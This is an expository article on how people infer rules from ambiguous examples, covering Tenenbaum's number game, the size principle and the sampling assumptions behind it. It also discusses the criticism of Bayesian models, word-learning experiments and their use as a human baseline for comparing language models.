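# Human rule induction from ambiguous examples as a baseline for language models

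## When several rules fit the same examples

Rule induction means inferring a general rule from particular cases. People do it when they work out what a new word refers to, and language models do something comparable when a user types a few examples into a prompt and asks about the next case. A few examples are almost never enough to determine which rule is right. Suppose a person learns that a hidden rule accepts the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, and must judge whether it also accepts 32, 20 or 87. Most people would accept only 32, because they take the rule to be "powers of two". Other rules fit the four numbers equally well but give different answers.

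| Rule that fits 16, 8, 2 and 64 | 32 | 20 | 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | yes | no | no |
| Even numbers | yes | yes | no |
| Numbers under 80 | yes | yes | no |
| Numbers under 100 | yes | yes | yes |
| Powers of two except 32 | no | no | no |

The examples fit every row of this table, and the table could be much longer. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (1999) counted the possibilities in *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning*. The numbers from 1 to 100 form 2^100 different subsets, and a rule could in principle pick out any of them. Each example halves the count, because for every subset that contains 16 there is exactly one other that differs only in lacking 16. Four examples therefore leave 2^96 subsets, or about 8 × 10^28. A rejected number would also halve the count, and it can remove a popular rival (a "no" to 20 rules out "even numbers"), but "powers of two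 except 32" would still fit.

A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule, treated as the set of items it covers, so "even numbers" and "numbers divisible by two" are the same hypothesis. Examples are *ambiguous* when they fit two or more hypotheses that disagree about new cases. The *intended rule* is the one that whoever gave the examples had in mind, and it can't be determined from the examples alone. The *human baseline* is people's recorded answers on the same items, against which researchers compare a model's answers. The intended rule and the human baseline often give the same answer, but they can differ. If a teacher thinking of even numbers happened to write down 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly everyone would wrongly guess that the rule was powers of two.

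Some of the competing hypotheses are subsets of others, as the even numbers under 100 are a subset of all the numbers under 100. Others overlap only partly. For example, 16 is both a power of two and a square, but 8 is not a square and 36 is not a power of two. Tenenbaum points to the same structure in word learning. A child who hears "dog" used for a beagle, a labrador and a dalmatian could take the word to mean those three breeds, all dogs, all pets or all animals, and adults seldom tell the child which things are not dogs. Children learn the word anyway, and Tenenbaum gives this as his reason for studying an otherwise artificial number puzzle.

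### The number game

In this puzzle, now known as the number game, people see a few numbers from 1 to 100 produced by a hidden rule and judge which other numbers belong. Participants in the original study read that the experimenter had written some short computer programs, each of which accepts or rejects numbers according to a simple arithmetical concept. Tenenbaum gave only four illustrations, two about mathematical properties (even numbers and powers of 3) and two about size (numbers between 30 and 45 and numbers less than 10), to avoid pushing people towards either kind of rule. He also told participants that the example numbers they saw were a random selection from those the program accepts.

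Eight people from the MIT community took part. Each saw eight example sets, built around three starting numbers.

| Starting number | Shown alone | Set that suggests a mathematical rule | Set of numbers close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | yes | 16, 8, 2, 64 | 16, 23, 19, 20 |
| 60 | yes | 60, 80, 10, 30 | 60, 52, 57, 55 |
| 81 | no | 81, 25, 4, 36 | 81, 98, 86, 93 |

Participants always saw the single numbers first, so that their answers to these could not be influenced by a rule that a longer set suggested. For each set, they rated 30 test numbers on a scale from 1 to 7. The booklet defined each point on the scale as a probability that the program would accept the number. For example, 1 meant below 5 percent, 4 meant 50 percent, and 7 meant more than 95 percent. The published averages are these ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. At the end, participants described in words the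 numbers they thought each program accepted.

People who saw only one example were unsure, but they still favored some numbers over others. They gave most test numbers similar ratings, usually below 0.5 but clearly above zero. When the example was 16, they rated 8 above 9 and 6, which suggests they noticed shared arithmetical properties, and 17 above 87, which suggests they also noticed closeness. Similarly, when the example was 60, they rated 50 above 51 and 63 above 43.

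Four examples that fitted a mathematical rule removed nearly all of this doubt. Tenenbaum reports in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* that people rated every test number close to 0 or close to 1, depending on whether it satisfied one rule: powers of two for 16, 8, 2 and 64, and multiples of ten for 60, 80, 10 and 30. He stresses that these rules are "in no way logically implied by the data". The second set also fits "multiples of five" and "even numbers", both natural ideas, but people chose the narrowest simple rule. In this *rule-based generalization*, people extend the concept to all numbers with a given property and to no others.

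With 16, 23, 19 and 20, which share no simple mathematical property, ratings were high near the examples and fell with distance. They dropped below 0.5 about two or three steps beyond the largest or smallest example, which is roughly the usual gap between neighbouring examples in the set. Psychologists call this *similarity-based generalization*. Many other answers again fit the data. People could have drawn the boundary much further out or looked for a complicated formula that yields these four numbers, yet all eight produced more or less the same gradient. With other sets, the ratings changed abruptly in places, at 50 and 60 after the examples 60, 52, 57 and 55, and at 70 after 81, 98, 86 and 93. This is apparently because people like to end a range on a round number, an explanation supported by their verbal descriptions.

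So the same people, in one session and with the same instructions, generalized by rule or by similarity depending on the example numbers they saw. Tenenbaum explains both patterns with a single Bayesian calculation, but the participants described a more casual process. They said they used a mathematical rule if one "popped out" at them and otherwise judged by how close a number was to the examples.

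The original study had only eight participants, and the model's own predictions guided the choice of the 30 numbers they rated. In *Active inference in concept learning*, Nelson and Movellan repeated the study with 81 people. The average ratings correlated at 0.87 with the Bayesian model's predictions, so the general pattern does not depend on the original eight participants. However, the ratings departed from the model after the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20. People were less than certain that 17, 18, 21 and 22 fit the rule, even though any unbroken run of numbers containing the examples would include them.

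People's choices of what to test also showed some doubt of this kind. In a further experiment, 29 students saw a set of examples and could then test one number of their choice. On the sets of close numbers, about a third tested a number inside the range, which is useful only to someone who suspects that the range has gaps. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, five of the 29 tested an odd multiple of five, which distinguishes "multiples of five" from "multiples of ten". In a later paper of the same title, *Active inference in concept learning*, Nelson, Tenenbaum and Movellan allowed for such suspicions by giving the model many rules with exceptions, such as "multiples of 10 except 30", and its fit to people's beliefs improved. People who settle on a rule may therefore keep some of the alternatives in mind.

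### A larger human baseline

Eight example sets are too few to compare people thoroughly with anything else. Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016), in *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game*, published 272,700 answers to a task modelled on the original, and researchers who test language models on the number game now use this dataset. It covers 606 participants and 255 example sets of one to four numbers, with answers about every number from 1 to 100 for each set. Participants answered yes or no instead of rating their confidence. As in the original task, some generalizations follow properties such as "even" or "power of two", and others cluster around a value such as 50.

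The example sets in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) came from 79 mathematical concepts. Each concept applies a function to a base category (all numbers, evens, odds, squares, cubes or primes). The function may leave the category unchanged or be as elaborate as 2^n + 1. An elaborate source concept can easily differ from the rule people see in the examples. The numbers 5, 17 and 33 all have the form 2^n + 1, but they are also odd, so a participant who says yes to 7 has given a sensible answer even though 7 doesn't fit the source concept. The dataset is therefore more useful for studying what people conclude than for marking their answers right or wrong.

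How ambiguous the sets are depends on which hypotheses we count. If we count every logically possible rule, every set is ambiguous. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) used a list of 33 mathematical properties and kept only the sets that fitted at least two, which left 146 of the 255.

Few people judged each combination of an example set and a test number. There are 25,500 combinations, so the published total averages 10.7 answers each. Padmanabhan and colleagues give an average of 12, and Bazigaran and Sohn give a minimum of nine. If twelve people judge one number and split six to six, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all such people who would say yes runs from about 25 to 75 percent. Even if all twelve give the same answer, the true share who would give it could still be about three quarters.

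Sampling error in a panel of twelve matters more for some conclusions than for others. When eleven of twelve people accept 32 and only one accepts 87, the difference is far too large to be chance. Averages over hundreds of sets are also reliable enough to study whether people as a group prefer narrow rules or how quickly their acceptance falls with distance, because errors on single items largely cancel. A narrow majority on a single item is less reliable. If 40 percent of people would accept a number, a panel of twelve would return seven or more yes answers about 16 percent of the time. A model that said no would then appear to disagree with people, although most of them would also say no.

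Nelson and colleagues considered even 29 responses per trial too few to estimate reliably how often people choose each number from 1 to 100. Their participants each picked a single number, so the responses were spread more thinly than yes/no answers to a fixed question, but the same caution applies to any claim about one number in one set.

Adding participants to the larger dataset would also not show whether people were guessing or disagreeing. A rating of 0.5 in the original study is an average of how confident people were. In the larger dataset, 0.5 means that half of the people said yes, which could happen because everyone was guessing or because half were quite sure of one rule and half of another. It is also impossible to follow one person across the whole collection, since each participant gave on average 450 of the 25,500 possible answers.

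Researchers have derived different human baselines from the same answers. Padmanabhan and colleagues use the majority vote, so a seven-to-five split counts the same as a unanimous vote. Bazigaran and Sohn use the proportion of people who said yes, which preserves disagreement but treats a noisy estimate as exact.

### The same choice for a language model

A language model can play the number game without special preparation through *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt (the text it receives before it answers). The examples don't change the numerical weights set by training, so any tendency to choose one rule over another must come from that earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

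Padmanabhan and colleagues used wording from the human experiment to tell a model that a computer program produces integers up to 100 and has produced 64 and 96. They then asked whether it would also produce 49. Both examples are even and are multiples of four and eight, so the model has to choose among several rules, with no more information than a person would have about which one the program follows. The models in these experiments have often chosen differently from people, for instance by showing no clear preference for the narrowest rule or by not generalizing beyond a single example.

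Suppose a model is given 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples of a rule and accepts 20 as another. Its answer fits "even numbers", a simple rule consistent with all four examples, but it departs from the human baseline, since people who see these numbers reject almost everything except powers of two. The model has missed the intended rule if the person who wrote the prompt meant powers of two, but if that person meant even numbers, the model is right and most people are wrong. The examples and the model's answer are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether a model that picks a different rule from people has made a mistake.

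## The size principle and hypothesis averaging

Tenenbaum explains people's answers in the number game with Bayes' rule, the rule for revising beliefs given new evidence. The calculation starts from a list of hypotheses, each with a *prior*, which is how plausible the hypothesis is before any example appears, and a *likelihood*, which is how probable the examples would be if the hypothesis were true.

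The likelihood depends on where the examples come from. In line with the instructions to participants, Tenenbaum assumed *strong sampling*: each example is an independent draw from the concept, and every member is equally likely to come up. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, so if the rule is "even numbers", the chance of drawing 16 is 1 in 50. There are only seven powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so if the rule is "powers of two", the chance is 1 in 7. For a set X of n examples and a hypothesis h with |h| members, the likelihood is

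p(X | h) = 1/|h|^n if h contains every example, and 0 if it doesn't.

The next step is to multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and divide by the sum of these products over the whole list. The result is the *posterior*, p(h | X), which is how plausible the hypothesis is once prior and likelihood are combined. The probability that a new number y belongs to the concept is then the total posterior of all the hypotheses that contain it:

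p(y belongs | X) = the sum of p(h | X) over every h that contains y.

This last step is called *hypothesis averaging*. The model doesn't have to select a single rule, so a number can get an intermediate probability when some plausible hypotheses include it and others don't.

### From one example to four

Suppose the list contains only four hypotheses, all equally plausible at the start, and the first example is 16. All four contain 16, so the example rules none of them out, but they differ in size.

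| Hypothesis | Size | Likelihood of 16 | Posterior | Contains 32 | Contains 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 7 | 0.143 | 0.486 | yes | no |
| Numbers from 11 to 21 | 11 | 0.091 | 0.309 | no | yes |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 0.040 | 0.136 | yes | yes |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.020 | 0.068 | yes | yes |

The posteriors of the hypotheses that contain 32 sum to 0.69, and those of the hypotheses that contain 20 sum to 0.51. The number 17 gets 0.31 because only the interval contains it, and 6 gets 0.07 because only "even numbers" contains it. The probabilities are graded and reflect both arithmetical properties and closeness to 16, as people's ratings did after a single example.

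The picture changes quickly as more examples arrive.

| Examples so far | Hypotheses that still fit | Odds of "powers of two" against "even numbers" | Probability of 32 | Probability of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 7 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 16, 8 | 3 | 51 to 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 2 | 364 to 1 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 2 | 2,603 to 1 | 1 | 0.0004 |

The examples rule out some hypotheses, since 8 lies outside the interval from 11 to 21 and 2 is not a multiple of four. "Even numbers" fits every example, but it becomes less likely because it includes so many numbers. Each new example multiplies the odds against it by 50/7, or about 7. This illustrates the *size principle*, which says that among hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones gain on larger ones exponentially as the number of examples grows.

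The same point can be put in terms of chance. Only six of the 50 even numbers are powers of two, so four random draws from the even numbers would all be powers of two about once in 4,800 tries. Examples that all fall in a narrow set, although a broad one was supposed to have produced them, are a *suspicious coincidence*, and the size principle is the mathematical form of that suspicion. (The formula allows the same number to come up twice. If it couldn't, the final odds would be about 6,600 to 1, which makes no practical difference.)

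The same calculation therefore produces both similarity-like and rule-like generalization, without switching between procedures. When 16 is the only example, the posterior is spread over several hypotheses that make different predictions, so averaging them gives graded probabilities. After four examples, nearly all of the posterior is on "powers of two", and the average for each number is close to 0 or 1.

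### What the prior contributes

Judging hypotheses by size alone would lead to absurd conclusions. "Powers of two except 32" has six members and "powers of two" has seven, so after 16, 8, 2 and 64 the likelihood of the first is higher by a factor of (7/6)^4, or 1.9. The likelihood of the set that contains only the four examples is 9.4 times that of "powers of two", yet anyone who adopted that set would accept no new numbers.

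Such rules seem implausible to people from the start, so they don't answer like this. The model represents this implausibility with a low prior. If "powers of two except 32" has a hundredth of the prior of "powers of two", the odds against it are still 54 to 1 after the four examples. Each further example that isn't 32 improves its odds by a factor of 7/6, so the two rules would become equally probable after about 30 examples in total. It is reasonable to start doubting "powers of two" at that point, because 30 random draws from the powers of two would miss 32 only about one time in a hundred.

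A learner must favor some hypotheses in advance to generalize from a few examples. If all 2^100 subsets of the numbers from 1 to 100 had the same prior probability, then after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, the learner would give every other number the same probability of belonging, about 0.48, and could not tell from the examples which other numbers belong.

Tenenbaum gave only 5,083 hypotheses a prior above zero, which excludes ones such as "powers of two except 32". He based his choice on a statistical analysis of people's judgments of how similar the numbers from 0 to 9 are to each other. The analysis grouped numbers by shared mathematical properties, as in {2, 4, 8} and {3, 6, 9}, and by nearness, as in {1, 2, 3, 4}. He used the same two kinds of hypothesis for the numbers up to 100. The 33 mathematical hypotheses are odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small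 numbers, and numbers that end in the same digit. The other 5,050 are all the possible intervals, such as 16 to 23.

Tenenbaum gave half of the total prior to the mathematical hypotheses, divided equally among them, and half to the intervals. The mathematical group's share is a free parameter, λ. He favored intervals of intermediate length by making each interval's prior proportional to |h| × e^(−|h|/σ). This prior is highest for intervals with σ members, where σ is a second free parameter that he set to 10.

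There are so many intervals that each gets very little prior probability. A mathematical hypothesis has a prior of about 0.015, roughly 67 times that of any one interval of ten numbers. The example with four hypotheses therefore gave the interval from 11 to 21 far too much weight by assigning it the same prior as "powers of two". In the full model, intervals affect the outcome collectively, because many overlapping ones contain any given example.

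Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an interactive version for students, shows the effect of λ. It uses nearly the same list of hypotheses, leaves 1 out of the powers, and sets λ to 2/3. After 16 alone, the probability of 32 is 0.34 and that of 20 is 0.17, lower than in the example with four hypotheses because the posterior is spread over many more. The number 17 gets 0.15. With λ at 1/2 it would get about 0.26, since only intervals contain both 16 and 17. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, λ hardly matters, because the shortest interval that contains all four runs from 2 to 64 and has 63 members, so its likelihood is 6,561 times lower than that of "powers of two". The prior has most influence when there are few examples, as in most of the tasks that researchers give to people and language models.

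### Shepard's law and its extension

When the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20, no mathematical hypothesis fits and only intervals remain. The shortest runs from 16 to 23 and has eight members. The interval from 15 to 24 has ten, and its likelihood is lower by a factor of only 2.4. Dozens of intervals of similar length therefore keep a noticeable share of the posterior. With Tenenbaum's prior, the probability that a number belongs to the concept is 0.72 for 24, 0.53 for 25, 0.39 for 26, 0.30 for 27 and 0.23 for 28. It falls below one half between two and three steps from the nearest example, about where people's ratings did.

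Each of these probabilities is roughly three quarters of the one before, and shrinking by a constant factor at each step is exponential decay. Psychologists knew this pattern long before the number game. *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization* (Shepard, 1987) proposed as a law that the probability that a response learned to one stimulus carries over to another falls off approximately exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Researchers arrange the stimuli in a space where generalization depends only on distance, so two colors are close if people or animals treat them alike, whatever their wavelengths.

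Shepard also offered an explanation for the exponential curve. Suppose a bird has eaten one berry of a certain shade and found it good. Berries in some range of shades are good to eat, but the bird doesn't know where the range begins and ends. A shade close to the first berry's falls inside most of the possible ranges that contain the first berry's shade, and a distant shade falls inside few. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) describes such a range as a "consequential" region that includes the known stimulus but is otherwise of unknown location, size and shape. The exponential curve follows mathematically from this assumption. Generalizing this way is a form of hypothesis averaging in which the hypotheses are regions instead of rules.

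The first of Tenenbaum's two extensions to the theory was to let hypotheses be any sets. "Multiples of ten" is not a connected region on the number line, but it can be included in the sum just as an interval can, so 50 can be more probable than 51 when the example is 60.

He also changed the likelihood. Shepard's version corresponds to *weak sampling*, the assumption that items were picked without regard to the concept and labelled afterwards. Any hypothesis that contains the examples then has a likelihood of 1, whatever its size. The choice between weak and strong sampling makes little difference to the shape of the curve with a single example, but it matters more with several. A textbook chapter, *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, works through a case with the numbers from 1 to 30. After the examples 10, 20 and 30, strong sampling gives "multiples of 10" a posterior of 0.99. Under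 weak sampling, "multiples of 10", "even numbers" and "all numbers" have equal posteriors, and further multiples of 10 would leave them equal.

Under strong sampling, the examples are less likely if the concept is an interval twice as long as the shortest one that contains them all. They are less likely by a factor of 2 after one example, 16 after four and 1,024 after ten, so people should extend a concept less far when they have seen more examples over the same range. They should extend it further when the examples are more spread out, because for a given number of examples the factor depends only on the ratio of the two lengths.

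In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum tested both predictions with six people. They saw dots on a screen and read that each dot stood for a healthy combination of insulin and cholesterol levels. The dots were random examples from an unknown rectangle of healthy levels, and the participants had to draw that rectangle. Across 216 trials, Tenenbaum varied the number of dots from 2 to 50. The width and height of the area they covered ranged from 0.25 to 8 units, in a window 24 units wide.

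People drew their rectangles beyond the outermost dots. The margin was larger when the dots were widely spread and smaller when there were many of them, and it grew more slowly with the spread when there were many dots. Weak sampling, with the prior that Tenenbaum used for it, implies the same margin on every trial, and always choosing the smallest possible rectangle implies no margin. Strong sampling produced the right pattern under two priors. One, which treats all scales alike, did not capture how the margin levelled off for widely spread dots. The other assumes a typical size for rectangles and, with that size set to 5 units, closely matched people's average answers. Only six people took part, but each completed every combination of spread and number.

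### How well the account fits the number game

For the number game, Tenenbaum compared the full model with two reduced versions that use the same list of hypotheses. The first drops the size principle, so every hypothesis that fits the examples has a likelihood of 1. The second keeps the size principle but replaces averaging with predictions based only on the smallest hypothesis that fits. The table shows the probabilities each version produces with the four hypotheses of the worked example. The last column shows how well each version, using the complete list, fitted the ratings of his eight participants. R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that a model's predictions account for.

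| Version | 32 after 16 | 20 after 16 | 20 after 16, 8, 2, 64 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.0004 | 0.91 |
| No size principle | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| No averaging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

Without the size principle, the model does well after one example but stays undecided after four, when people are sure that 20 doesn't belong. Without averaging, it does well after 16, 8, 2 and 64 but fails in the other cases. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, it accepts exactly the numbers from 16 to 23, whereas people's acceptance declines gradually. After 16 alone, with the complete list of hypotheses, it accepts only 16, because the smallest interval containing 16 has no other member.

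The full model also fit best in a word-learning experiment. Participants saw one or three objects with an invented name (three dalmatians, for example, or three different dogs) and picked out other objects with that name from a set of 24. After one object they generalized by similarity, and after three they mostly chose the narrowest category that fit. R² was 0.98 for the full model, 0.83 without the size principle and 0.76 without hypothesis averaging.

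Evidence from other researchers also supports the size principle, though *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* calls the case for treating it as a law like Shepard's "far from conclusive". Earlier tests needed extra assumptions. The paper introduces a more direct test and finds broad support across varied datasets.

The figure of 0.91 probably overstates how well the model would predict new people. Nelson and Movellan's correlation of 0.87, from a larger group, corresponds to an R² of about 0.76. The model also can't capture people's doubts about gaps in a range, because every interval is unbroken. Nor can it capture their preference for round boundaries, because an interval's prior depends only on its length.

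Both faults are easy to repair. Rules with exceptions allow for gaps, and a higher prior for intervals that end on round numbers would produce the round boundaries. But if a modeler can remove every discrepancy by adjusting the prior, a good fit may reflect the modeler's ingenuity more than how people think.

### The objection that the prior can explain anything

The psychologists Bowers and Davis argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that Bayesian theories of the mind in general are unfalsifiable, because researchers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions (which state how good or bad each outcome is) in many arbitrary ways until the model matches the data. They add that these theories rarely predict the data better than other theories do. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* supports the charge with case studies in which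 several probabilistic models suit the same task but only some of them agree with the results. It also warns that researchers may select the tasks on which such models do well. This concern applies somewhat to the number game, since the model's predictions guided the choice of test numbers in the original study.

With a free choice of prior, a Bayesian model can reproduce any answers about new numbers, as long as they are all given after the same set of examples. Suppose someone who has seen only the example 16 gives 20 a probability of 0.9 and 32 a probability of 0.2, and rejects every other number. No familiar rule would lead to these answers, but a model reproduces them exactly if its hypotheses are {16}, {16, 20} and {16, 20, 32}, with priors of 1/21, 14/21 and 6/21. Dividing each prior by the size of its hypothesis and normalizing gives posteriors of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The probability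 is then 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 for 20 and 0.2 for 32.

Choosing priors to fit the ratings stops working once the same priors have to be used for other sets. In this case, if the person learns that 20 belongs too, the model predicts that the probability of 32 will drop from 0.2 to 0.16. If the person becomes more confident about 32, the model is wrong. Tenenbaum's model had to account for the ratings of 30 numbers after each of eight sets, using the same values of λ and σ throughout. The objection is therefore weaker than it looks against these two free parameters, but stronger against the list of hypotheses, which involved many more choices.

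A prior alone also can't explain why people generalize more narrowly when they see more examples. Under weak sampling, the odds between two hypotheses that both fit are the same after four examples as after one, because neither likelihood changes. A prior can make "powers of two" more plausible than "even numbers", but it can't make that advantage grow. In the rectangle task, weak sampling implies that extra dots within the same area should leave people's answers unchanged, whatever their prior, but people's margins were smaller when there were more dots. This is the best evidence for the size principle, because it doesn't depend on guessing the right prior.

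Bowers and Davis also criticize the choice of likelihood, but in the number game and the rectangle task, the instructions told participants that the examples were random members of the concept, so that choice was not arbitrary. Where people aren't told how the examples were chosen, strong sampling is a guess about what they assume. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, treat strong and weak sampling as two extremes.

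Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that Bowers and Davis misdescribe why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them, and that they never compare the Bayesian framework with specific alternatives. Tenenbaum's study does fairly well on the second point, because he compared the full model with two older ways of learning concepts. But both were reduced forms of his own model and used his own list of hypotheses. The comparisons show that the size principle and averaging are needed given that list, but not whether a quite different theory would do as well.

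Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that a model's success is weak evidence for its particular priors and likelihoods, because another combination would probably fit the data equally well. This seems right for individual priors in the number game. A fit to average ratings can't establish that people find "multiples of ten" exactly as plausible as "cubes", as Tenenbaum's equal priors imply.

A related criticism is that some Bayesian work neglects psychological mechanisms. Jones and Love (2011), in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, call such work "Bayesian Fundamentalism" and prefer a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that considers rational analysis and mechanisms together. They also ask researchers to separate advances in the mathematics of inference from contributions to psychological theory. One reply, *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* (2011), argues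 that Bayesian models do not reject mechanisms and should meet the same empirical standards as other models.

Participants in the number game described a casual process that doesn't sound like a sum over 5,083 hypotheses, which gives some support to Jones and Love's concern. Tenenbaum thinks the model describes what people compute and leaves open how they do it. He suggests that the brain may approximate the full calculation with two simpler processes, one that resembles the model without the size principle and one that resembles the model without averaging. If so, people could match the model's answers closely without carrying out its steps, and so could a language model.

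The most direct way to limit a modeler's freedom is to derive the hypotheses from something other than the answers they are meant to explain. In the word-learning experiment, Tenenbaum derived them from participants' judgments of how similar the objects were, and added a preference for everyday categories such as "dog". Sanjana and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization* went further by constructing hypotheses automatically, with a prior that counteracts the size principle's tendency to favor sets that are too narrow. For the number game, similarity judgments suggested only the two kinds of hypothesis, and Tenenbaum listed the individual hypotheses himself. His list omits numbers of the form 2^n + 1, one of the source concepts in the larger dataset, so his model could not infer that rule from any number of examples.

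## What people assume about how the examples were chosen

The size principle depends on strong sampling, which the number game's instructions described. People who learn a word or read a few sample answers usually aren't told how the examples were chosen, so their conclusions depend on what they assume.

Suppose a village has 40 animals. Twenty are dogs, and five of the dogs are Dalmatians. A visitor learns that three of the Dalmatians are "feps" and wonders whether the word means "Dalmatian" or "dog". A villager may have picked three feps at random and pointed to them, or the visitor may have pointed to three animals at random and the villager said each time that it was a fep. The table gives the probability of picking these three animals in each case. The odds are for a visitor who found both meanings equally plausible at the start.

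| Who picked the animals | If "fep" means "Dalmatian" | If "fep" means "dog" | Odds for "Dalmatian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The villager, from the feps | (1/5)^3 = 1/125 | (1/20)^3 = 1/8,000 | 64 to 1 |
| The visitor, from all the animals | (1/40)^3 = 1/64,000 | (1/40)^3 = 1/64,000 | 1 to 1 |

When the villager picks the examples, the sampling is strong. There are four times as many dogs as Dalmatians, so each Dalmatian multiplies the odds of "Dalmatian" over "dog" by four. When the visitor picks, the sampling is weak. The chance of pointing to three Dalmatians then depends only on how many animals the village has, and the villager would say yes to a Dalmatian under either meaning. The two meanings therefore remain equally likely however many Dalmatians the visitor points to. To decide between them, the visitor has to point to another kind of dog.

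### One Dalmatian or three

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum compared adults and children on word-learning tasks like the one Tenenbaum used to test his model. Participants again saw one or three examples of an invented word and had to decide which other objects it applied to. The objects included Dalmatians, other dogs, other animals and unrelated things, with similar sets for peppers and trucks. The table shows how often people applied the word to other members of the everyday category, such as dogs that weren't Dalmatians.

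| Participants | After one example | After three of the same narrow kind | After three varied members of the everyday category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 adults, choosing from 24 objects | 76% | 16% | 91% |
| 36 children aged 3 and 4, choosing from 24 objects | 31% | 13% | 47% |
| 36 other children of the same age, answering yes or no about 10 objects | 40% | 6% | 75% |

Adults were much less willing to include other dogs after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one. A learner who only eliminated hypotheses would have answered the same way both times, because the two extra Dalmatians fit every meaning that the first one left open. The children's answers were noisier, especially when they had to choose from all 24 objects. In that experiment, the rise from 31 to 47 percent was not statistically significant.

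Nobody knows how many dogs there are in the world, so a modeler needs a substitute for the size of each category. *Word learning as Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Xu, 2000), an earlier report on the adult experiment, used people's judgments of how much the members of a category differ from each other. On this measure, the likelihood favors "Dalmatian" over "dog" by about 4 to 1 after one example and 65 to 1 after three, almost the same as in the imaginary village. Adults still extended the word to other dogs after one example, and the model accounts for this with a higher prior for everyday categories such as "dog".

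The last experiment in the table also tested whether children were simply counting how often they heard the word. The experimenter named one object three times for some children and three different objects once each for others. Both groups heard the word three times, but only the children who saw three objects mostly restricted it to the narrow category. Strong sampling implies this result, since pointing to the same pepper three times provides only one independent example.

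### The dispute over replication

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, proposed that the narrowing comes from attention and memory. People tend to compare three nearly identical objects when they are shown side by side, so they notice and remember the details the objects share. If so, the effect should depend on seeing the objects together.

Their first experiment showed the objects together and replicated the effect. Nineteen adults extended the word to 48 percent of the other members of the everyday category after one example and to 11 percent after three. A second experiment, with 20 adults, showed the three objects one after another for a second each. The result reversed, and the adults extended the word to 31 percent after one example and 53 percent after three. Raising the number of examples to six, which should make the coincidence more suspicious, did not restore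 the effect.

However, the two experiments also differed in trial order, because participants in the second always saw the sets of three before the single objects, whereas Xu and Tenenbaum's adults saw the single objects first. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) varied order, timing and two other details of the procedure in 12 online experiments with 50 participants each. They measured the narrowing with Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. A positive value means people generalized more narrowly after three examples than after one.

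| How people saw the three objects | Single examples first | Sets of three first |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| One after another | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

Both earlier results replicated, but the order of the examples explained most of the difference between them. When single examples came first, the effect was large whether or not people saw the objects together. When Spencer and colleagues showed the objects together and put the sets of three first, the gap between one and three examples was only 8 percentage points in one experiment and 4 in another, compared with 38 in their main replication. They had checked the effect of order but concluded that it did not matter.

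Lewis and Frank suggest that people don't treat the trials as separate. Someone who has already seen three chili peppers may treat a single chili pepper as a fourth example and generalize narrowly from it. This fits the data, because order mainly changed the answers to single examples. It is harder to explain why giving the fourth pepper a different name made no difference, since people usually expect different words to mean different things. Lewis and Frank think participants may not have paid much attention to the names. They also have only a speculative explanation for why the effect reversed, instead of disappearing, when people saw the sets of three first and the objects appeared one at a time.

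The narrowing itself therefore holds despite the dispute, at least when people see the single example first, as they did in Tenenbaum's number game. The effect is less reliable when people don't see the examples as a set. In the three experiments in *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, adults who saw the examples in separate situations showed little narrowing, even after five examples. The Bayesian model also predicts that children who know more about a category will generalize more narrowly from several similar examples, but Jenkins and colleagues (2015) found that these children generalized more broadly.

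### Who picked the examples

Even a robust narrowing effect would not show that people reason about sampling, because comparing similar objects could also make them generalize more narrowly. A more direct test is to keep the examples the same and change who picks them.

Xu and Tenenbaum did this in a separate study with computer-drawn objects that belonged to narrow categories within broader ones. The experimenter always named the first object. For some participants, she then named two more from the same narrow category. She asked the others to find two more themselves, and promised the children a sticker if both were right. These participants chose objects that looked like the first, and she confirmed their choices.

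Participants who picked their own examples ended up with essentially the same three as those taught by the experimenter, but they couldn't have drawn them from the concept because they didn't yet know what the word meant. As the Bayesian account predicts, both adults and children extended the word to the broader category when they had picked the examples themselves, and kept to the narrow one when the experimenter had taught them. An explanation based only on comparing the objects would not predict this difference.

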